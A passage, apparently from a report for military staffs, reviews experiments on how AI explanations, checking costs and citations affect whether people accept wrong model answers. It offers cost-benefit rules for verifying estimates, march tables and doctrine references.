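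L / G > p·Δa / ((1−p)·Δb)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Explanations would lead people to accept 99 more of the right ones and between four and five more of the wrong ones. Dividing 99 by 4.6 gives 21.5, so the explanations do net harm if accepting a wrong answer costs more than about 21.5 times what accepting a right one gains. The break-even point changes quickly with the model's accuracy:

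| Model is right | Extra right answers accepted, per 1,000 | Extra wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 23 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 88 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 99 | 4.6 | 21.5 |
| 99% | 109 | 0.5 | 237 |

In the bridge example, if rejecting correct advice means a one-hour detour and accepting wrong advice blocks the column for a full day, the ratio is 24. At that ratio, explanations from a model that is right 90% of the time would do slightly more harm than good. If the bridge collapses under a tank, the ratio is far higher. For the layout of a paragraph, where an error takes a minute to fix, the ratio is close to one and explanations are worth having.

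The break-even ratio of 21.5 is much less precise than it looks. If the responses are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the 4.6-point rise runs from about −2 to 11 points. An 11-point rise would lower the ratio to nine, while a 2-point fall would mean that explanations do no harm. The evidence of harm is stronger when the answers with and without sources are combined, because explanations then raised acceptance of wrong answers from about 73% to 80%, a difference that would be unlikely by chance alone.

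The balance also looked worse when the answers already had source links. In that case, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. That puts the accuracy threshold at 57% and the break-even ratio at about 6.7 for a model that is right 90% of the time. The researchers found no reliable evidence that sources changed the effect of explanations in this way, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, a staff should not treat 21.5 as a safety margin. The calculation also assumes that people would react to a model that is right 90% of the time as they did to Theta, which was right half the time.

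### Traces, summaries and one-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in a study of false trust. They used hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Their participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow some of the reasoning but mostly could not solve the problems. An infantry officer reading an estimate from an unfamiliar section is in roughly the same position.

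The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, its full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation with arguments for the answer, and a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

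The accuracy formula gives the share of wrong answers people accepted. With half the answers wrong, it rearranges to b = a + 1 − 2 × accuracy. Applied to the paper's figures for a and accuracy, this gives:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers (a) | Accuracy | Accepted wrong answers (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% |
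| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% |

The paper also directly reports how often wrong answers were accepted, with figures about a point different (54%, 54%, 51% and 58%). Two-sided explanations had the lowest rate, at 47%.

These numbers do not support the paper's stronger claims. Palod and colleagues write in the abstract that traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so on this evidence they helped. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about five. This result is close to what Kim and colleagues found, and gives a similar accuracy threshold of about 27%.

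In their introduction, Palod and colleagues go further and claim that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided explanations. They attribute this result to the participants' limited knowledge, but it still contradicts the claim in their introduction.

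Their significance tests don't support the claim either. The tests compared each condition only with two-sided explanations, not with the answer alone. The only significant difference in acceptance of wrong answers was between one-sided and two-sided explanations. A rough 95% interval for the difference between one-sided explanations and the answer alone runs from about −10 to 18 points, so the study is compatible with both no effect and a large one. The researchers would have needed nearly 400 people in each condition to detect a five-point difference reliably.

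The study's most useful result may be about faithfulness. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. But the one-sided explanations, which participants most often found helpful, came from a different model. DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, and DeepSeek V3 had written the one-sided explanations afterwards.

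When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer correct 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were right. A feeling of understanding may have made people less careful. But participants judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called the trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

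Palod and colleagues got the one-sided explanations by instructing the model to explain why the answer was correct. A staff officer gives much the same instruction when he asks a model to justify the second course of action for the decision briefing. He will get a case for that course whether or not it is the best one, and the commander who reads the case later may not know how the officer worded his request.

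### Convincing reasons for false claims

People may find reasons for a false claim more persuasive than reasons for a true one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to each rate 20 trivia statements or news headlines on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Participants then saw AI feedback, which was honest for some statements and deceptive for others, and could change their ratings. Some saw only a label marking the statement as true or false, while others also saw an explanation.

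Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. This may partly be because someone who already thinks a true statement is probably true has more room to doubt it than to become surer of it. A tendency to reflect before answering did not necessarily protect people.

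Here, a "deceptive" explanation is one that argues for the wrong answer, so a model can produce one by mistake. One example from Danry and colleagues blames vaccine production for climate change. It names two real manufacturing processes, lyophilization and chromatography, and draws a false conclusion from them. A model's paragraph on a river crossing could likewise name the right bridge and engineer unit but be wrong about the load the bridge can carry.

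Faulty logic did make explanations less credible. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Every bridge on ROUTE BLUE can carry 70 tonnes, and our tanks weigh less than that, so they can cross" is valid, but it is useless if one of the bridges is rated at 40 tonnes. "ROUTE BLUE is the main supply route, so tanks can cross its bridges" is invalid. A reader can see the gap in the second argument from the text alone, but needs other information to discover that the first has a false premise.

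This fits Kim and colleagues' finding about contradictions. In both studies, people relied less on bad explanations when the text itself contained the fault. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer such warnings, and a larger share of the remaining errors will come with internally consistent explanations. Newer models also make fewer errors, so the total number that people accept could still fall. Neither study measured the net effect of these two trends.

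### Explanations that absorb contrary evidence

The Army laboratory's study of persuasive explanations found that they raised reliance on GPT-4o but not accuracy. To find out why, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. Explanations led people to follow both more often, and the increase was as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, or larger in some groups.

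The researchers did this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is only suggestive. The lack of an accuracy difference is also weak evidence that explanations are harmless. GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases. If explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by five points, accuracy would improve by two points, a difference that could easily go undetected in a study of 320 people in eight groups.

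One of their examples shows how an explanation can weaken a reader's doubts. GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old manager earned more than $108,000 a year. She worked only 28 hours a week, which seems like a reason to doubt the prediction. The neutral explanation acknowledged this, then added that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The persuasive version suggested that her short hours could mean a high hourly wage. The data contained no information about bonuses, stock options or her hourly wage.

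A reader who had noticed the short hours would find them already addressed in the explanation. The same can happen in staff products. A model's recommendation of a course of action with a single supply road might include the sentence "reliance on one road simplifies traffic control". This is true, but it presents the plan's main weakness as an advantage. An officer about to object might decide that the planners had considered the problem, even if nobody had.

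### Models as judges of explanations

Lukassen and colleagues used language models in place of people to test whether written explanations help with practical tasks. A forecasting program predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 turned SHAP values for 60 of its predictions into prose. The same two models then acted as readers. In the first of five experiments, they estimated how far off each prediction was.

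In that experiment, the model readers chose the right error range 41.7% of the time when they had all the underlying numbers and 39.2% when they also had the prose. Their stated confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without the prose and 3.92 with it. Neither difference was reliable. According to the abstract, explanations never improved accuracy across the experiments but did raise confidence, as did text without useful content. When the forecasting program received unusual inputs, explanations seemed to make the model readers worse at flagging unreliable predictions.

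This is weak evidence about people, since a model's confidence rating may not respond to text the way an officer's does. It is more relevant to a staff that uses one model to review another's estimates. The reviewing model may be less likely to flag a bad estimate if it also receives the first model's explanation. A staff could test this by planting errors in old estimates and having the reviewing model check each estimate twice, with and without the explanation.

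## The cost of checking an answer

Checking takes time that the staff needs for other work, so even careful officers leave some answers unchecked. Polished, confident text can make an error seem too unlikely to be worth looking for. An officer may also skip a check because an explanation has satisfied him, though a good explanation can make the check quicker. Experiments suggest that people accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easy or when they gain something by being right.

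### Reliance as a choice about effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is partly a choice, whereas some researchers treat it as a bias that people can hardly avoid. People who get an answer from an AI system can do the task themselves, verify the answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so they verify only when they expect the benefit to be worth the work. They may weigh this up without being aware of it.

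The researchers tested the idea on 731 online participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and only one was connected to the start. The AI named the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people did without help. In some conditions it also showed its path. Whenever its answer was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

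| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Larger maze (25 × 25 instead of 10 × 10), no path shown | Rose |
| Highlighted the path in a 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 maze | No reliable change |
| Highlighted the path in a 50 × 50 maze | Fell |
| Wrote the path out ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Rose |
| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |
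| Paid 50 cents for each right answer instead of one cent | Fell |

The written directions described the same path as the highlighting, but participants had to follow them step by step. They accepted wrong answers about as often with written directions as with no explanation at all. A language model's description of a convoy route is like those directions, because an officer has to plot each turn on a map to discover that the route crosses a river where there is no bridge.

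In the last experiment, participants could give up part of a payment of 100 credits, worth ten cents, to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits, or about two cents, for a highlighted path than for a written explanation, so they did place some value on easier checking.

The stakes were small, so the results may not carry over to serious decisions, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. The zero in the table comes from only 15 people. The explanations were also unrealistically good, since every wrong path had a visible fault. A fuel estimate based on the wrong number of trucks can have no visible fault at all.

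### When an explanation makes checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They listed 29 comparisons from published studies and checked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair did better than either alone with or without the explanation, so the explanation may have added nothing.

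The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were public. One of the five successes is the maze study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Some problems are slow to solve but quick to check. Suppose a supply officer has to fit 30 loads onto 12 trucks without overloading any of them. Finding an arrangement may take a lot of trial and error, but if a model lists the loads on each truck, he can check its answer by adding up 12 short columns. If the model only writes that it "balanced the loads to maximize efficiency", he has to find an arrangement himself.

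The explanation also has to match the question. A model might recommend ROUTE BLUE as the fastest of three routes and give its length and the expected speed. The officer can then confirm that BLUE takes four hours, but not whether the other two take longer. Fok and Weld make the same point with a maze in which people must pick the nearest of three exits. They predict, but did not test, that showing the shortest path to each exit would help and that showing only one path would not.

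Finding a fault in an explanation may not save any time. The answer might still be right, so the officer has to work through the problem himself.

This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer. When an answer had no links, participants could check almost nothing except whether the explanation contradicted it.

### When a check is worth the time

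The cost-benefit account can be written as a rule. Let e be the officer's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and C the cost of the check. If he doesn't check, he expects to lose e·L. If he does, he pays C and still expects to lose e·(1−d)·L from errors the check misses. He should therefore check when

e·d·L > C

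This leaves out the time needed to correct an error. If a correction takes R hours, L − R replaces L.

Suppose a model drafts a fuel estimate. Checking it against the unit's records takes an officer one hour and catches 90% of errors. An error that gets through takes the staff 40 hours of replanning to fix. If the officer thinks there is a 5% chance of an error, he expects checking to save 0.05 × 0.9 × 40 = 1.8 hours. That is more than the hour it takes, so he checks. If fluent prose lowers his estimate to 2%, the expected saving falls to 0.72 hours and he does not check. Checking saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 1/36, or about 2.8%.

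Better prose hasn't changed how often the estimates are wrong. If the true error rate is still 5%, 100 estimates contain five errors on average, and checking them all would take 100 hours and save 180. The officer who believes the rate is 2% expects the checks to save only 72 hours, 28 fewer than they take, so he skips them. At the true rate, that decision loses the staff a net 80 hours.

The size of this effect in officers is unknown, but some civilian data are consistent with it. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 conversations in which the company's model Claude made an "artifact", such as a finished document or a working program, with 8,621 in which it did not. When there was an artifact, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. These differences are small, and the artifacts' polish may not have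 caused them. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* notes that users may have checked the work elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

A cue can also raise e more for wrong answers than for correct ones. In the uncertainty-display experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw an uncertainty rating for the whole answer reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. Among people who saw no rating, the two rates did not differ significantly.

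Time pressure can lead the officer to skip a check, just as polish can. If he has one free hour before the briefing and could save three hours of confusion by fixing a march table, using that hour for the fuel check means giving up those three hours. He would then skip the check even at an e of 5%. But an error that strands a company under fire is far worse than losing 40 staff hours. If he valued that loss at 4,000 hours, a one-hour check would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.03%.

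In the maze experiment, the person who did the checking also received the bonus. In a headquarters, the supply officer spends the hour checking, but a battalion elsewhere runs out of fuel if a wrong answer gets through. If he thinks mostly of his own workload, he will check too little. The captains who described their brigade's exercise for the Modern War Institute recommend naming a validator for each type of product, which would give at least one person a reason to care about L.

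An officer can follow the rule sensibly and still be unlucky. Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. They would ask whether people relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the model. By that standard, an officer can reasonably skip a check if a long record shows that the model almost never makes that kind of error, but not because the answer is well written.

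### What a staff can check in an estimate

The values of C and d vary a great deal within a single staff estimate:

| Part of the estimate | What to check it against | Explanation that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and unit data | The unit's records | Every input with its source and date, and the calculation line by line |
| Distances and march times | A map | The route drawn on the map, with the length and speed of each leg |
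| Doctrine | The manual | The exact passage and its paragraph number |
| Enemy intent | Nothing available in time | The evidence for and against, and what the staff should see if the forecast is wrong |

A fuel estimate is easier to check when it includes the arithmetic. An officer with the vehicle list can check "120 trucks × 80 km × 0.5 litres per km = 4,800 litres" in a minute, but "Fuel requirements account for current fleet size and terrain" contains no figures for him to check.

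In May 2025, staff at the US Army War College, which teaches senior officers, tested Scale AI's planning system, Donovan, in a week-long classified war game and found that they could not leave such sums to it. According to Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them and had trouble recalling earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory. Wilcox and Pfaff don't say how many of its answers were wrong, or by how much. They add that the problems remained because the contract didn't allow the government to pay for improvements.

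Many newer systems can run a calculation in code, which should make the arithmetic more reliable. The officer still has to check the inputs, because using last month's truck count gives the wrong amount of fuel even if the multiplication is correct.

A plan can also require more resources than the force has. In July 2025, a team on a War College course for theatre army staffs used Donovan, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a war game set in the Pacific. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed the problem 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

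They describe this evidence as anecdotal, and one player's remark can't show how common such deference is. But comparing what the plan needed with what the force had would have exposed the fault before play began, and a useful explanation would have listed the two side by side.

**Distances and march times.** Wilcox and Pfaff say that Donovan's lack of geographical reasoning made it even less reliable for movement tables. Colonel Ryan Bell, the commander of the brigade at Fort Polk, makes a similar complaint in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. He says that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", so his staff did not use them to develop courses of action. He found them useful for producing orders quickly, and thought they could help test a course of action that people had already developed.

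A planner can measure a road on a map in a few minutes, so C is low and d is high. C rises and d falls if the model gives only a total time. If it gives a length and speed for each leg, an officer who knows that trucks can't do 50 km/h on a mountain track can go straight to the leg that assumes they can.

An officer with the doctrine manual open can compare a quoted definition with the original in seconds. Deciding whether the passage applies to his situation takes longer. The citation can also be false or misleading, as the next section discusses.

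**Enemy intent.** Staff might be able to check a claim about where the enemy is now by sending a drone, but they cannot check a prediction about what he will do days later until that time comes. An account in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a staff exercise in which, by the third day, the model was projecting the enemy's order of march, tempo and key objectives five days ahead. The author valued these projections because they helped the staff plan future operations, but the staff had to plan around detailed claims before they could verify them.

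Staffs mostly check such claims by talking them over. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows students meeting in November 2025 to validate a model's version of the enemy's reaction. Discussion can catch a forecast that is physically impossible or that ignores a known enemy unit, but staffs have little evidence for judging the rest. Fok and Weld cite research which found that a group member with the right answer can convince the others only if the group has enough information and a shared way of working out the answer, and the others can recognise it as right. An engineer can show colleagues that a bridge is rated at 40 tonnes and the tanks weigh 70, but intelligence officers who disagree about an enemy general's intentions have no comparable way to show who is right.

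When d is close to zero, checking the forecast isn't worth the time under the rule, however large the loss. A low d doesn't make the forecast trustworthy, though. The staff would do better to spend the time on a reserve, a second plan or reconnaissance that could show early that the forecast is wrong.

The staff can at least find out whether the model's prediction is stable. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a series of tests for recommendations that can't be checked against a known right answer. Suppose the model predicts an attack from the north instead of the south. The staff asks again several times, then swaps the order of the two options. If the prediction changes, it has no real support. If it stays the same, the staff adds reasonable details, such as heavy rain, and then tries related situations, to see how widely the prediction holds.

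In trials on 100 choices between two options, recommendations that passed more of these tests tended to be the ones people agreed on. The association was statistically reliable for six of seven models. However, people's agreement on a recommendation does not prove that it is correct. A model could also pass every test by repeating the same mistaken assumption about the enemy, so failing a test is more informative than passing one.

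Checking each statement in an estimate does not reveal what it leaves out. In another War College exercise, students wrote a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Wilcox and Metcalf report that neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, and that the person running the exercise noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take the omission as evidence that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations. One missed topic is weak evidence for such a broad claim, particularly as the students missed it too.

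A model may even help here if the staff asks it for questions instead of answers. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer had one generate questions such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort broke through thirty minutes early. Officers can quickly see whether such a question is worth discussing, so a bad one wastes very little of their time.

The War College's findings come from 2025 and may understate what newer systems can do. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* describes a later trial in which AI could pass the college's oral examination. A speaker on War Room, the college's online publication, now calls AI "a good staff officer" that will still make mistakes. If e has fallen, staffs can reasonably check less, but they need to measure the fall for each kind of task, because doing well in an oral examination is weak evidence of accuracy on march tables.

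### How much people check

Language models also increase the amount of material to check. In the exercise described by Small Wars Journal, summaries that had rarely been longer than three pages grew to an average of 20. At two minutes a page, reading one takes 40 minutes instead of six, not counting time spent checking sources. Bell's brigade used AI to process more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days. Spending one minute on each would take about 417 hours, or roughly four people working ten hours a day for all ten days.

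Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. But *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that about 85% of the users it surveyed cross-check AI output against other sources. Both figures could be accurate, since someone who usually cross-checks may still accept some answers without checking them.

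*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 38% of participants said they always verify what a model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. One participant said they verified more when a wrong answer would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they didn't know enough to judge it. Another said they verified only answers that "seem wrong or unclear", a habit that would fail with a model whose wrong answers are as clear as its right ones.

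*Alignment Debt* reports that 92% of people who had found AI output unreliable verified it, compared with 81% of others. This fits the idea that e drives checking. Google was the most common tool for checking, but an officer on a secret network or in a command post that has lost its connection could not use it.

All these figures are self-reported, and people tend to make themselves sound careful. Even so, chatbot users in the more recent *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they double-checked only to a moderate degree, and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume responses are accurate until proven otherwise. None of these surveys shows how much officers check.

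*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their working sessions thinking about and verifying an AI assistant's suggestions. Programmers can often test a suggestion by running it, but a military staff has no equivalent way to test whether an operation order will get a convoy to its destination.

Time spent checking an answer reduces the time the tool saves. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) makes this point about everyday users, for whom a model saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing take less effort than the old way of working. One participant stopped using models to find research papers because sorting out the fake ones took as long as searching. By contrast, the Army's spot-report tool saves over 18 minutes a report, so an officer could spend five minutes checking each one and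 still finish more than 13 minutes sooner.

A headquarters with thousands of reports could check a random sample instead. At one minute each, 200 reports would take three hours and twenty minutes. If ten contained errors, the staff could estimate the error rate at about 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%. The officer would then have a measured value of e for that kind of report, instead of guessing it from how well the reports read.

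## Doctrine citations and source links

A reference to a manual should make an answer quicker to check, because the officer can go straight to the passage. It can also reassure him enough that he does not check. In one experiment, links to sound sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers, although most people did not open the links. In another, citations raised trust ratings, but few people checked the sources.

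### How a tool finds a passage and cites it

A language model that answers from its training alone does not consult any documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. Park, In and colleagues (2026) describe such a pipeline for US military doctrine in *SALUTE*. They used it to write training examples for a military language model, but a tool that answers officers' questions would follow much the same steps.

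Someone first has to prepare the document store. Park and colleagues collected 8,119 public documents from the US services and the Pentagon, converted the PDFs to text, split the text at section boundaries and removed near-duplicates.

When a question comes in, the software searches the store in two ways. A keyword search favours passages that share the question's rarer words. The other search uses embeddings, long lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software can score each passage by

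similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

where q is the question's list and p the passage's, treated as arrows in space. The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction. The software then reorders the best candidates using a second measure of relevance, and the language model writes an answer from the top few.

The reliability of a reference depends partly on how the tool attaches it. In the safer design, the software numbers the passages, the model puts a number after each sentence, and the software turns the number into a link. The model can choose the wrong number but can't cite a document that isn't on the list. If the model instead writes out the reference itself, token by token, it can cite a document that doesn't exist. Some tools write the answer first and then search for pages that resemble it. Like reasons written after a recommendation, those links played no part in producing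 the answer.

### Where citations fail

Suppose an officer asks how far apart his trucks should drive tomorrow night. An invented manual, *Road Movement* (2025 edition), sets the gap at 100 metres by day in paragraph 4-12. Paragraph 4-13 sets it at 30 metres by night without headlights, so that each driver can see the truck ahead. The right answer is 30 metres, but the tool could go wrong in any of these ways:

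| The tool's answer | Fault | What the officer finds if he looks it up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres, paragraph 4-41 | Invented reference | Chapter 4 ends at paragraph 4-30 |
| 20 metres, paragraph 4-22 | Real passage that doesn't support the claim | A rule about parked trucks |
| 50 metres, paragraph 4-13 of the 2016 edition | Superseded manual | A paragraph that matches the answer |
| 100 metres, paragraph 4-12 | Right rule, wrong case | A current paragraph that matches the answer |

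Looking up the reference exposes the invented paragraph and the one about parked trucks. It is much less likely to expose the old edition or the daytime rule, because the officer finds the figure he expected. In the checking rule, d is therefore low for those two faults, even though the check takes almost no effort.

**Invented references** have become rarer, but retrieval has not eliminated them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had entirely fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models given real web search results still fabricate 3–13% of the web addresses they cite. If those errors are independent, a staff paper with 20 links has a 46–94% chance of containing at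 least one fabricated address.

Fabricated references often contain real parts. Walters and Wilder found many that paired real authors with fictitious titles. The paper on reference hallucinations describes an analysis of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which 27% had only some details wrong. The AI researchers named on those papers missed the fakes even though they knew how language models work. A military equivalent would be a real manual number with the wrong title, and an officer who recognizes the number could easily accept the citation.

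A cited passage may not support the claim. A passage can score high on similarity to the question because it covers the same subject, without answering it. For example, a rule about gaps between parked trucks shares most of its vocabulary with one about gaps between moving trucks. The model may also combine two passages and cite only one. Kim and colleagues, whose experiment on explanations also tested source links, cite a study which found that popular AI search engines often made unsupported statements and gave inaccurate citations.

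The similarity formula does not include a document's date. If the two editions of paragraph 4-13 differ only in one number, they will get almost the same score, and the one from the superseded manual may rank first.

How a team prepares its documents can make this worse. Park and colleagues removed tables of contents, reference lists and other front and back matter as low in information. That is sensible for training a model, but an Army manual's opening pages usually state which edition it replaces. Removing near-duplicates could also delete the new version of a paragraph and keep the old one, unless someone sets the software to keep the newer version.

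Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, reports that a model based a question for an Army doctrine test on an outdated manual. The person creating the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer, told Stenson that models can also confuse their source materials. One incident can't show how common the problem is, but the material changes quickly. If a unit uploaded the Army's monthly list of approved terms in spring, its copy could be out of date by summer.

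The model can quote a current rule perfectly and still apply it to the wrong case. The officer may not have mentioned that the convoy moves at night, or the software may have separated the rule from its heading, "Daylight movement". Someone has to compare the rule's conditions with the mission's to notice the mistake. A captain who has driven in a blacked-out convoy would probably see at once that nobody can follow a truck 100 metres ahead in the dark.

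### What citations do to trust ratings

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether people trust an answer more when it has citations, and whether the citations must be relevant. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot, which replied with up to three sentences from ChatGPT. Each person got answers with either no citations, one or five, and rated each answer from 1 to 10 for trust. Some of those with citations got real search results for the answer, while the rest got links found for earlier participants' questions. All citations appeared as bare numerals, and people saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over one.

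Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, so a single citation seems to have produced most of the increase.

According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. The detailed results support this only weakly. In the researchers' regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving trust about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. The direct comparison they describe covers only answers whose citations people had checked. In that comparison, trust was slightly lower with random citations (7.55) than with none (7.73), and the difference was not reliable.

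The 0.27-point penalty is hard to explain. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a random citation looked exactly like a real one until it was checked. For those checks to account for the whole penalty, the checked answers would have had to lose nearly three points each, but those with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points below the mean for all cited answers. Much of the penalty may therefore come from chance differences between the people in each group.

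If chance can produce a gap of that size, the 0.4-point benefit of having citations is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The main test also treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them.

Even the 9.8% probably overstates how many people read a source, because the researchers counted a mouse passing over a citation numeral as a check. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw only one, but a mouse is also more likely to pass over a numeral by accident when there are five.

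People who checked citations tended to give lower ratings. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust, but the study can't show whether the checking or the lower trust came first. The study was based on the theory that people monitor what they distrust, which would mean that doubt led to the check. After uncovering a random citation, people rated the chatbot's next answers about as highly as before.

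### What real links do to answers

Ding and colleagues did not score the chatbot's answers, so the extra trust may often have been deserved. Kim and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, because they had planted them. In half of the answers from Theta, their fictional model, they included three clickable links to real, relevant web pages:

| | Answer alone | Answer with links | Answer with explanation | Answer with both |
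|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Opened a link when Theta was right | – | 28.2% | – | 25.0% |
| Opened a link when Theta was wrong | – | 27.9% | – | 22.1% |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.90 | 5.51 | 5.44 |

When answers had no explanation, adding source links cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points (rough 95% interval 3 to 17, treating responses as independent). Agreement with right answers rose by six points, which on its own could be chance. If both changes are real, links, unlike explanations, improve accuracy no matter how often the model is right.

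Most people ignored the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures show how agreement with wrong answers varied, combining answers with and without explanations:

- 80.5% when the answer had no links
- 75.8% when it had links and the person opened none
- 63.0% when the person opened at least one.

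A little over half of the overall fall therefore came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link. The smaller fall among people who opened nothing may be chance, or seeing the addresses may have made them think again. People also chose whether to click, and those who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to do so, so the 63.0% can't all be credited to reading the source.

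Even with a relevant and generally accurate page open, people still agreed with the wrong answer almost two times in three. The links led to whole web pages, so participants might not have found the line that mattered. A doctrine tool would have the same problem if it opened a 200-page manual at the cover. Opening the manual at the cited paragraph, such as 4-13, would make the answer much easier to check.

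People may check sources more when someone is watching. In their smaller study with the real ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues watched participants over video calls, and the participants checked sources in 64% of cases. One had accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then opened a source and found that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size. The two studies used different questions and tools, so being watched is only one possible reason for the difference. But a staff could try asking the drafter to show a colleague each cited passage.

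### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ding and colleagues' study suggests that citations contribute to misplaced trust, while Kim and colleagues' suggests that they protect against it, partly because the two studies measured different things. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90, but fewer people agreed with the answer. Kim and colleagues might also have concluded that links make people trust wrong answers if they had collected only ratings.

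The sources also differed in quality. People who opened one of Theta's links had a fair chance of finding the fact that contradicted the answer, whereas those who opened one of Ding and colleagues' random links could learn only that the citation was irrelevant. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy, but neither study measured how many wrong answers people accept when the links are bad.

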